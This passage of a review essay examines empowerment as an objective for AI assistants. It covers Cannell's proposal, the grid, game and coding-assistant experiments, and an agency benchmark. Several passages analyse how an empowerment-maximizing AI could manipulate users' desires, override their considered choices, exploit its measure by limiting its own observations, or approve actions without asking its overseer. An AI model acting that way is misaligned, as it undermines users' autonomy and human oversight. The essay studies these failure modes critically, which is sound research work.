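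The robot on nine tiles is a counterexample. Once it knows that the reward is in a corner, it should leave the centre for good, however patient it is. The theorems about power-seeking don't support the limit either, because they show what is optimal for most goals, and a person's goal may be an exception.

Cannell's better version of the claim is that gaining options now serves whatever people want to do with them later. He suggests telling the AI system to maximize human empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048. Its goal would then not depend on how people used their options in 2049. Byrnes agrees this would solve the problem he raised.

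But the right date to stop adding options depends on what people want. An agent that can keep doubling the number of places it can reach should stop much sooner if it would like most of them than if it would like only a few. An AI system that didn't know how easily people were satisfied could not tell when they had enough options.

Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only long-term wants, which is why his title includes "almost". He would have the AI system learn people's short-term wants directly, along with how they weigh the present against the future. He also thinks most spending converts one kind of option into another. A trip in a submarine, for example, costs money but provides knowledge and a good story to tell friends. He allows for exceptions, such as an expensive meal that someone eats alone at home. His view of spending is sometimes right, but nearly every experience leaves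 a person with something, so one could use the same reasoning to call almost any purchase an investment.

Byrnes suspects that once an AI system had learned enough about people's other wants, the empowerment objective would be unnecessary or harmful. A system that wanted people to flourish could work out that they need options. In Byrnes's view, the system would then treat empowerment as a means to that end, as people do. This objection is persuasive, because deciding when people should use up their options requires much of the knowledge that Cannell hoped to do without.

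### Fences and addictive drugs

Some restrictions protect people. One critic of Cannell's essay gave the examples of fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that keep fingers away from live wires. An AI system that removed all of these would give people more options but probably make their lives worse.

Cannell replies that such restrictions usually increase empowerment in the long run, since death, disability and addiction take away far more options than a fence does. A child who can go to eight places, one of them by jumping down the stairs, has 3 bits of empowerment, and a fence reduces this to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If a fall would leave the child with no options at all, the fence increases expected empowerment when the chance of a fall is more than about 6 per cent. This threshold would be much lower if the calculation included the many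 years of life at stake.

This answers the examples well, but it raises the problem of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The critic argued that a perfectly rational person wouldn't need a fence, so the AI system would need to model human irrationality, which is very hard. Cannell disagrees, arguing that although a child may not understand what the fence is for, the AI system can use its own, better knowledge of the world to calculate the child's empowerment.

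This seems right for a child, but an adult mountaineer may understand the danger and still want to climb. The same calculation could justify keeping the mountaineer at home, because it includes the options lost in a fall but not the value of reaching the summit. If the AI system used the mountaineer's own beliefs instead, it would avoid some of this paternalism, but it could then raise the mountaineer's calculated empowerment by encouraging false beliefs about what they could do. Neither version distinguishes a factual mistake from unusual values.

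### Objections without an adequate reply

People sometimes deliberately and permanently give up options. Parents take on duties that last for decades, and protesters chain themselves to trees. In the most serious case Cannell's readers raised, someone who has lived happily for 500 years decides after careful thought to die. Cannell agrees that an AI system designed only to empower that person would never support the choice, though by then it might have made them too powerful for it to stop.

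Cannell counts this in favour of his proposal, because he thinks any AI that truly served people would prevent suicide. In his example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man a small brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, the man would have wanted someone to prevent this, and he would probably accept a cure now. Cannell adds that suicidal thoughts come from suffering, and that most people would rather end the suffering than their lives. This is a strong argument for offering treatment and preventing suicide in such cases. It doesn't cover a considered decision that no illness has distorted, or a dying patient whose suffering nobody can relieve. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow assisted dying. The argument also doesn't justify stopping people from making less drastic commitments, which a system that maximized only empowerment would discourage too.

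An AI system might also protect people's options by changing what they want. Suppose someone is equally likely to save their money, which would leave them with 3 bits of empowerment next year, or to spend it, which would leave them with 1 bit. Their expected empowerment next year is 2 bits. The AI system can raise it to 3 by persuading them to want only to save. Their empowerment today doesn't change, because channel capacity depends on what they could do, not on what they are likely to want.

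Cannell expects a very capable AI system to produce wealth itself, because that would be more effective than making people better at producing it. But this doesn't remove the system's incentive to stop people from spending the wealth. He also says the system would have to preserve people's identities, using a conservative model of humanity that limits how much people can change. This would help, but someone would have to decide which changes were acceptable, and an AI system that maximized empowerment would have a reason to make every change within that limit.

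Byrnes returned to this problem in a later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that nobody has found a precise way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. A ban on changing people's goals would be too broad, because even true information can change what someone wants. An AI system that didn't care what people ended up believing would be bad at explaining anything difficult. He suspects that the ordinary distinction depends on an idea of free will in which a person's choices have no earlier causes, and that a system able to predict people very well would have little use for it.

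Cannell's essay suggests that AI systems will have to solve such problems for themselves anyway. Byrnes doubts that the solution would work for people. An AI system whose goal is to make paperclips can resist manipulation simply by protecting that goal, but people are still finding out what they want and need help that leaves them room to change their minds.

Another reader objected that a large amount of influence can be useless. The reader imagined an AI system that makes a person sit at a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. On a smaller scale, suppose a panel has ten switches and each of its 1,024 settings produces a different outcome. The panel gives its user 10 bits of empowerment, whether or not the user knows which setting does what. Someone who wants a particular outcome can get it if the panel is labelled, but has only one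 chance in 1,024 if it isn't. Cannell wants to count only what people can realistically work out, which is a step towards a solution, but he would need a new measure to do that.

He is also unsure how to weigh people against one another. He suggests empowering humanity as a whole, perhaps by treating it as a single coordinated agent. But people often want incompatible things, and an option for one person can endanger others. The critic who defended fences also gave the example of an AI system that teaches people an easy way to build a nuclear weapon in a garage.

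## Assistants that raise a user's control without inferring the user's goal

An assistant that misjudges its user's goal can be worse than no assistant. Suppose someone walks towards a corner of a garage to fetch a ladder, but a robot guesses that they want the bicycle next to it and stacks boxes in front of the ladder to clear a path to the bicycle. Several research groups have tried to prevent such mistakes by building assistants that raise the user's empowerment without guessing the user's goal. Their studies, the first of which appeared two years before Cannell's essay, used small tasks in which the researchers could check whether the user succeeded.

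### Two blocked doors

The usual approach treats helping as an assistance game, a framework from the mid-2010s. A user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the user knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the user act. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an assistant has a reason to interact with the user to resolve its uncertainty. It also has no reason to deceive the user, because its reward depends on the user's real goal and not on their approval. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) notes that solving the game exactly is generally intractable, because it requires planning for every goal the user might have. The assistant can also go wrong if the user doesn't behave as it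 expects, or if the user's goal isn't one it considers possible.

Suppose a user stands in a hall with two blocked doors, and the assistant has time to clear only one. The left door leads to a study and the right door to three other rooms.

| Door the assistant clears | Places the user can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 bits |
| Left | 2 | 1 bit |
| Right | 4 | 2 bits |

An assistant that maximizes empowerment clears the right-hand door. If the user is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, this is the better choice three times in four. But if the user wants the study, the assistant has cleared the wrong door, and it would have done so even after watching the user tug at the left-hand one.

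An assistant that infers goals would use the user's first step as evidence. Suppose users take their first step towards the door they want nine times in ten. After a step to the left, the probability that the user wants the study, which is behind the left door, rises from 25 to 75 per cent, so the assistant clears that door. It would clear the door the user wants 90 per cent of the time. But if its designer had left the study off the list of goals, it would always clear the right-hand door and do no better than the empowerment assistant.

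### A trapped figure and a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), made the first direct comparison of the two approaches. They trained assistants with the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the user's empowerment, and *c* sets how much it counts.

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant could move the blocks but wasn't given the person's goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures, counting the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and taking the logarithm of that number. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from either two candidates or every cell on the grid. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which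 the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, two candidates including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers goal, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
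| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal by mistake. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made any progress before time ran out. A real person would probably have found a way to object, so the experiment may exaggerate this weakness. The experiment also favoured empowerment, because freeing the person opened up much of the grid at once and the assistant didn't have to choose between one set of rooms and another.

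True empowerment takes too long to calculate while someone is playing a game, so Du and colleagues simulated a few random futures and used the variance of the final states, which measures how widely they are spread, as a stand-in. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Two possible end points 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 and give 1 bit of empowerment, while ten end points spaced 1 metre apart have a variance of 8.25 but give 3.32 bits. Variance also rises with random disturbances that the user can't control, so Du and colleagues had to assume that noise is weak and the same everywhere.

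They tested the stand-in with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program called a copilot could override the player's commands. It couldn't see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. Each person practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 with each of two copilots without knowing how they differed. Both copilots earned a reward for successful landings, and one also earned a bonus for the variance of the lander's possible positions, estimated from ten random futures.

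Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier. They gave it a higher average score for leaving them in control (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked. Some players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the lander but reduced their control over sideways movement.

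Du and colleagues describe this as the first use of an empowerment-like measure to help real people, and doubling the success rate is a substantial effect. However, the copilot had learned about the task from rewards for landing in the right place. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Byrnes's objection to Cannell applies here on a small scale, because landing uses up most of the spacecraft's options, and an assistant that gives too much weight to options will prevent it.

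### Counting the places someone else can reach

Du and colleagues' assistant needed a simulator to try out possible futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They reasoned from Turner and colleagues' theorems that giving someone more options should, on average, be a good way to help them when the helper doesn't know their goal.

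Their helper assisted another program, the leader, and they measured the leader's choice in three ways:

- discrete choice, the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps
- entropic choice, the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps, given how the leader behaves
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action

The first two measures hold the helper's actions fixed, because otherwise the helper could raise the score by moving around. Like causal path entropy, entropic choice counts randomness that the leader can't control.

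Immediate choice is the easiest measure to calculate, but a helper could raise the score by making the leader less sure what to do. A leader that is equally likely to make any of four moves scores 2 bits, while one that makes the best move 97 per cent of the time, and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, scores 0.24 bits.

In the first test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. A helper with a long horizon and enough concern for the future passed both tests. A helper with a short horizon could fail the second by blocking the entrance to the passage to keep the leader out of a place with few options. This is the same mistake as with the two doors, since what the leader wanted was in the place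 that scored badly. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method with horizons from 1 to 12 steps, and it passed both tests only with a horizon of 2.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used immediate choice to train helpers in two harder games. In one, the leader could collect an apple only if the helper stood on another side of it at the same time. The helper learned to cooperate about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers, who caught the leader less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. They think this is because the leader's choice changes at every moment, which gives the helpers much more to learn from than the reward, which changes mainly when someone catches the leader.

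In a last test, a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of them. When the distribution was random, the consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34 per cent of the time. With a helper that maximized choice, they failed 7 to 8 per cent of the time, about the same as with a helper trained on the consumers' rewards.

The results show that choice can be a good guide even when the helper gets no reward for the leader's success. But the experiments involved no people, and in the apple-collecting and tag games the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's program. A helper that had to estimate a person's intentions from their behaviour would have a noisier signal.

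### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a method that would still work when the surroundings were too complex to simulate or count. Their assistant maximizes the user's effective empowerment, which depends on how the user actually behaves:

E = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

where the outer E[ ] is an average over what might happen, aₜ is the user's action at step *t*, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount γ determines how far ahead s⁺ tends to be. At γ = 0.9, it is about ten steps on average. Because the sum covers the whole future, the assistant may do something now that gives the user more control later.

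To calculate the mutual information, the assistant would need to know how likely every future state is after every action. Contrastive learning avoids this by training a network to tell true pairs of things from false ones. The method works as follows:

1. Let the user and the assistant act together, and record each state, both actions and a later state.
2. Train three networks that each produce a list of numbers. The first, φ, takes the present state and both actions. The second, φ′, takes the state and the assistant's action but not the user's. The third, ψ, takes the later state.
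3. Score how well a present and a later state match by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their lists and adding up the results. Adjust the networks so that true pairs score higher than pairs mixed up from different recordings. Do this for φ with ψ and for φ′ with ψ.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. Apart from a constant, the difference approximates log [P(s⁺ | state, both actions) / P(s⁺ | state, assistant's action)], which is how much the user's action helps to predict the later state.
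5. Use this difference as the assistant's reward, train the assistant to increase it, and return to step 1.

This comparison serves as the assistant's reward, so the assistant is rewarded for clearing a blocked door if the user's steps towards it would then make a difference. Song and colleagues later used a similar comparison to measure the empowerment of language models.

The claim by Myers and colleagues that effective empowerment helps users reach the states they want, not just any state, is only partly true. Suppose the user in the hall wants the study nine times in ten, and otherwise is equally likely to want each of the three rooms on the right. If the room they want is blocked, they wait in the hall. Treating the walk to a room as one action, the user's effective empowerment is 0.47 bits if the assistant clears the left door and 0.63 bits if it clears the right. The right door scores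 higher unless the user always wants the study, because even rare trips to three different rooms add variety to the user's actions. If the user always wants the study, both doors score zero, since an action that never varies carries no information.

### Blocks and onions

Myers and colleagues compared the contrastive method with the older one on Du and colleagues' grid, using the original two blocks as well as five, seven and ten. With two blocks, the contrastive method learned more slowly but eventually did about as well as the older one. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

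They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant worked from images of the kitchen, and a program trained to imitate recorded human players played the role of the user. The table gives the average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
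| Asymmetric | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. It could have finished filling a different pot that was nearly full, but the user's action would have mattered less there.

The contrastive method clearly improves on the method based on the variance of random futures. The comparison with goal inference is less informative because the method that inferred rewards was a weak example of its kind. It did no better than a random assistant in the ring-shaped kitchen and much worse than one in the cramped kitchen.

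### When control leads to reward

Myers and colleagues also proved what they believe to be the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and a user's reward. If *J* is the average reward the user obtains over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where *e* is about 2.718 and β measures how consistently the user picks better actions. With β = 2, the user chooses an action worth one unit more than another 7.4 times as often. In that case, effective empowerment of 0.04 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27.

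The theorem requires a long horizon, with γ close to 1. It also assumes that the user can eventually reach every state, that the user chooses actions as β describes, and that rewards are random and favour no state over another.

The proof depends on what the user's actions reveal about their goal. Over a very long horizon, a single action has little direct effect on where the user ends up, but it can help predict this by revealing what the user wants. It can do so only if the user's actions depend on their goal. The proof assumes a user who acts almost at random unless some actions bring more reward than others. So if the user's actions are informative, the user must be able to earn some reward.

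This is only a lower limit, so an assistant that gives the user less empowerment could still leave them with more reward. The assumption about goals also excludes a user who nearly always wants the study. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) examined how far the connection extends. They considered an agent that learns a set of skills, then finds out the reward and picks the best skill for it. For worlds with discrete states and a prior that treats all states alike, they proved that the mutual information between skills and future states again sets a lower limit on the average reward.

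They also showed that more information need not mean more reward. Suppose one hall leads reliably to either of two rooms, giving it an empowerment of 1 bit. A second hall leads to three rooms, but someone who aims for one of them gets there 85 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two, so its empowerment is only 0.83 bits. Yet if each room's value is a random number between 0 and 1, someone who aims for the best room can expect a value of 0.69 in the second hall and 0.67 in the first.

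The link between empowerment and benefit to the user weakens further when states are continuous. A heater with 1,024 distinguishable settings between 20.00 and 20.01 degrees gives its user 10 bits of empowerment but no more comfort than a single setting would. Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment can grow without limit in such cases while the benefit shrinks towards zero. They proved a similar result for priors that favour some states over others, as people's goals usually do. It holds because the agent may have a lot of control over things that don't affect its reward. Their results support Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that empowerment is useful for a range of goals, but only under restrictive conditions.

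### What has changed since

Myers and colleagues noted that their assistant had to learn by trial and error alongside the user, and that they had not tested it with real people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) removed both limits for one task by training a coding assistant on existing text and testing it with 18 people.

Goal inference has improved too, which weakens the original case for avoiding it. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. By their count, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. One part of the system predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and another uses these predictions to plan. When someone removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, it removed the other extra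 blocks. People needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

At least for goals that resemble one another, this result contradicts Du and colleagues' finding that goal inference fails when there are many possible goals. The assistant had not seen the test houses, but it had trained on other houses, so it could expect walls and a roof. That training would have helped much less if the person had wanted to dig a canal.

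Mathematical work has also made assistance games easier to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which the person chooses an action that makes their goal clear and the robot interprets the action as a signal of that goal, so it can identify the goal in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds.

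The contrastive method also needs to observe the user's actions, which may be difficult outside a game. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant might exploit the measure if it could restrict its own observations. They don't want an assistant to discourage a couple from having a child because parents have fewer choices of holiday, but nothing in the objective prevents this. These studies left out people other than the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that these people can lose control as the user gains it.

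Du and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches. On their grid, an assistant that had mistakenly put a block on the goal could have recovered by switching to empowerment, since moving the block away would have given the person more options. In the hall, a combined assistant would clear the right door if it had no evidence of the user's goal, and the left door once it had seen them step towards the study.

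## A coding assistant trained with an empowerment objective

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a large block of code and then spend time fixing the one part that was based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues used a method they call Empower to train a coding assistant to write only what the programmer was obviously about to type, and to stop where the programmer faced a choice. In a program that sorts a list of people, for example, the lines that read in the names are routine, but the assistant can't predict whether the programmer wants to sort by surname or by age. As far as the researchers know, they were the first to train a language model to empower its user.

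### Where to stop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Empower uses these probabilities to turn finished programs into training examples:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token after the cut, given all the text before it.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a cost of −log₂ *p* bits, so that expected tokens cost little and surprising ones cost a lot.
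4. Add up the costs and keep the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold, η.
5. Train the assistant to produce exactly this continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

The number of tokens kept is therefore

i* = max { i : −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η }.

Suppose the threshold is 1 bit and the four tokens after the cut have these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Total so far |
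|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 2.95 |

A threshold of 1 bit on the negative log-likelihood of the continuation keeps only text to which the model assigned a probability above 50 per cent. The first three tokens together had a probability of 65 per cent, but adding the fourth lowered it to 13 per cent, so the assistant learns to write the first three and stop.

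The result depends heavily on the threshold. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 bits in their simulations, which would keep only the first token here. In their study with people they used 4 bits, which would keep all four tokens and so write past the choice. A suggestion can also end where there is no choice to make, because the rule limits how much the assistant guesses in total, which isn't quite the same as stopping at decisions. If every token had a probability of 98 per cent, a threshold of 1 bit would end the suggestion after 34 tokens.

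Empower needs no ratings from users, because it assumes that programmers would accept a suggestion identical to what they wrote. In these experiments, however, the "human" code came from Google's language model Gemma 3. It wrote one solution to each of 4,138 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, and the researchers kept the solutions whether or not they worked. An untrained copy of the assistant estimated the probabilities from the code alone, so code that would be obvious to anyone who had read the problem could look like a choice.

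### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated programmer, also a language model, on 554 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The researchers compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning to continue for a fixed number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

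| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
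| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% | 16.1% |

Empower did best in every row. The October 2025 abstract reported an average gain of 192 per cent over supervised fine-tuning, but the pass rates don't support that figure. With Gemma as the programmer, the gains over the 20-token version range from 93 to 151 per cent and average 117. The only gain close to 192 per cent is for Llama 3.1 8B with the larger Llama model as the programmer. The abstract that Ellis and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 omits the 192 per cent figure and keeps the main results of the study with people.

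Supervised fine-tuning was a weak baseline, which makes doubling its pass rate less impressive. With the larger Llama model as the programmer, all three assistants did worse after fine-tuning on 20 tokens than before. Empower's gain over the best alternative in each row was between 10 and 151 per cent, and the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

The simulation also favoured cautious assistants, because the simulated programmer couldn't change code it had already accepted. One bad suggestion could ruin a program, whereas a person would have corrected the mistake. The simulation didn't include a programmer working alone, so the results show which assistant was best but not whether any of them was better than no assistant.

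Acceptance turned out to be a poor guide to success. The larger Llama model accepted 54 to 60 per cent of suggestions from the untrained assistants with a ten-token limit, compared with 32 to 49 per cent of Empower's, yet it solved fewer problems with them. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A program that fails scores zero, and one that works scores

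0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

Someone who reads 400 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 tokens scores 0.87 for a working program, while someone who writes all 600 tokens alone scores 0.74. Empower had the highest average on this score too, for every combination of programmer and assistant.

### Eighteen programmers

In the study with people, Ellis and colleagues gave each of 18 participants one of two Python problems, either simulating a player walking on a grid with lava or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then attempted the same problem again with each of two assistants, for 15 minutes each. Both assistants were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was not and could suggest at most 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

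Fourteen of the 18 participants, or 78 per cent, said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Seventeen said they had deleted less of its work. The editor also recorded what people did:

| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
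|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher with Empower, and people deleted 26 per cent fewer characters per accepted suggestion. But Empower's suggestions were also 47 per cent shorter, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent of the text they accepted from the other assistant.

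*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses another main measure of quality, the share of all code that comes from accepted suggestions. On the same assumption about length, Empower contributed about 570 characters per person that survived deletion, and the untrained assistant about 1,430. People seem to have preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program. They may have wanted to make the decisions themselves, or long and frequent suggestions may have annoyed them.

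Participants had already worked on the problem alone, so most must have known what they wanted to write. This favors an assistant that finishes the user's thought over one that proposes an approach. The reported results also don't cover whether anyone solved the problem faster.

### Would a simpler rule do as well?

In the simulations, the assistants trained to write 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random number up to 30 all did worse than Empower. This is decent evidence that where a suggestion ends matters, not just how long it is. The study with people doesn't isolate the effect of where suggestions end, because the untrained assistant also made longer and more frequent suggestions than Empower and had no practice on contest problems. Any of these differences could explain why people liked it less.

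Ellis and colleagues did not test two better comparisons. The first is an untrained assistant that cuts off its own suggestions when their total negative log-probability reaches the same threshold. If it did as well as Empower, the stopping rule would explain the result and the training would be unnecessary. The second is an assistant that always stops at the end of a line, where many programmers pause to think.

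Simple rules can make suggestions less annoying. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) changed only how long an assistant waited before showing a suggestion. With no delay, programmers dismissed 8.7 per cent of rejected suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too soon to have read them. A fixed delay reduced this to 1.3 per cent. A delay that adjusted to the programmer's recent acceptance rate reduced it to 0.36 per cent and increased acceptance. A well-chosen delay and length limit might therefore have achieved much of what participants liked about Empower, though the simulations suggest that a length limit alone would not have matched its pass rates.

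### From predictability to empowerment

Empower's stopping rule is a cutoff on a model's confidence, and an engineer could have invented it without having heard of empowerment. Ellis and colleagues connect the two through effective empowerment, the version of the measure based on how the user actually behaves. If *A* is the next token the programmer would write and *L*⁺ is some later text of the program, then

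I(A; L⁺ | text so far) = H(A | text so far) − H(A | L⁺, text so far) ≤ H(A | text so far).

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. A token that the programmer would almost certainly write has an entropy near zero, so writing it can't give the programmer much empowerment. An assistant that writes it for the programmer takes away almost no empowerment and brings the programmer to the next real choice sooner.

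Low entropy guarantees low empowerment, but a high-entropy choice can still be unimportant. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result". The choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and because the name appears in all the later text, it also has 1 bit of effective empowerment. The program does the same thing either way, yet the formula gives this choice as much weight as an even choice between two ways of solving the problem.

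Calculating the entropy would require knowing how likely the programmer was to write each possible token. Ellis and colleagues substitute a language model's probabilities and use only the token that appears in the program, instead of averaging over everything the programmer might have written. They call this a rough approximation. For example, if programmers write one token nine times in ten and another one time in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the single-token estimate is 0.15 bits for programs with the common token and 3.32 bits for the rest. With a threshold of 1 bit, the choice between these tokens could end the suggestion in one program in ten and have no effect in the others.

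The method also treats the programmer's behaviour as fixed. In *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell cite earlier findings that predictive text makes people write faster but more predictably, and examine whether GitHub's coding assistant has a similar effect on the names programmers choose. If an assistant made its users more predictable, Empower would let it write more of their code, even though, by the formula, their own choices would carry less empowerment. Training would not correct this, because it never measures how much control programmers have after the assistant acts. The earlier assistants that learned from video games did estimate that control.

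The difference between predictable and unimportant decisions could matter more outside programming. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that act automatically whenever the user would predictably take the same action. Suppose a manager approves 99 invoices in 100. Each approval adds only 0.0145 bits, so an agent with a threshold of 1 bit could approve 68 in a row before asking. But the manager checks invoices to catch the one in 100 that shouldn't be approved. A designer could make the agent ask before doing anything expensive or irreversible, but would then have to judge what is important to the user, which the method was supposed to avoid.

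### Scoring assistants on support for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, approached the same concern from the other side. They didn't train an assistant but tested 25 existing ones for behaviour that supports human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting on their surroundings. They chose six behaviours, drawing on philosophical and scientific theories of agency:

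| Behaviour | Situation in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The user leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | The user includes one false statement among many facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | The user asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
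| Encourage learning | A student asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a relationship, such as romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible user messages and rated their quality. The researchers sorted the best 2,000 into 500 groups of similar messages and kept the most typical one from each group. Another OpenAI model, o3, then judged each assistant's replies, starting at 10 points and subtracting points according to a fixed list. In one test, a student wanted help understanding why a statistical measure kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. One model suggested an experiment with random data and scored 10. Another explained the answer, lost 7 points for doing so, and scored zero after further deductions.

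To check o3's ratings, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, o3's ratings had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human rating. Individual people's ratings had an agreement of only 0.32 with the average of the others. This makes o3 a reasonable stand-in for a panel of raters, but people agree little about what supports agency.

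Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were much more likely than xAI's to leave important decisions to the user (59.5 per cent against 17.8). But they scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1 per cent, while Meta's scored highest, at 56.2. GPT-5 and other recent models asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, but Anthropic's score for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90 per cent with Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 per cent with Claude 4.

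These behaviours don't form a single trait. Respecting an unusual value means going along with the user, while deferring a decision means refusing the user's request. Someone who hands over a decision after careful thought has also made a choice, but the benchmark penalizes an assistant for accepting it. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that people shouldn't rely on current language models for consequential decisions after one short exchange. That is sensible advice, but it is a judgement about what is good for users, much like the paternalism that critics found in Cannell's proposal. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should treat the scores as a diagnosis, not a target. The tests cover only single replies, and nobody followed real users to see whether they gained more control over their lives.

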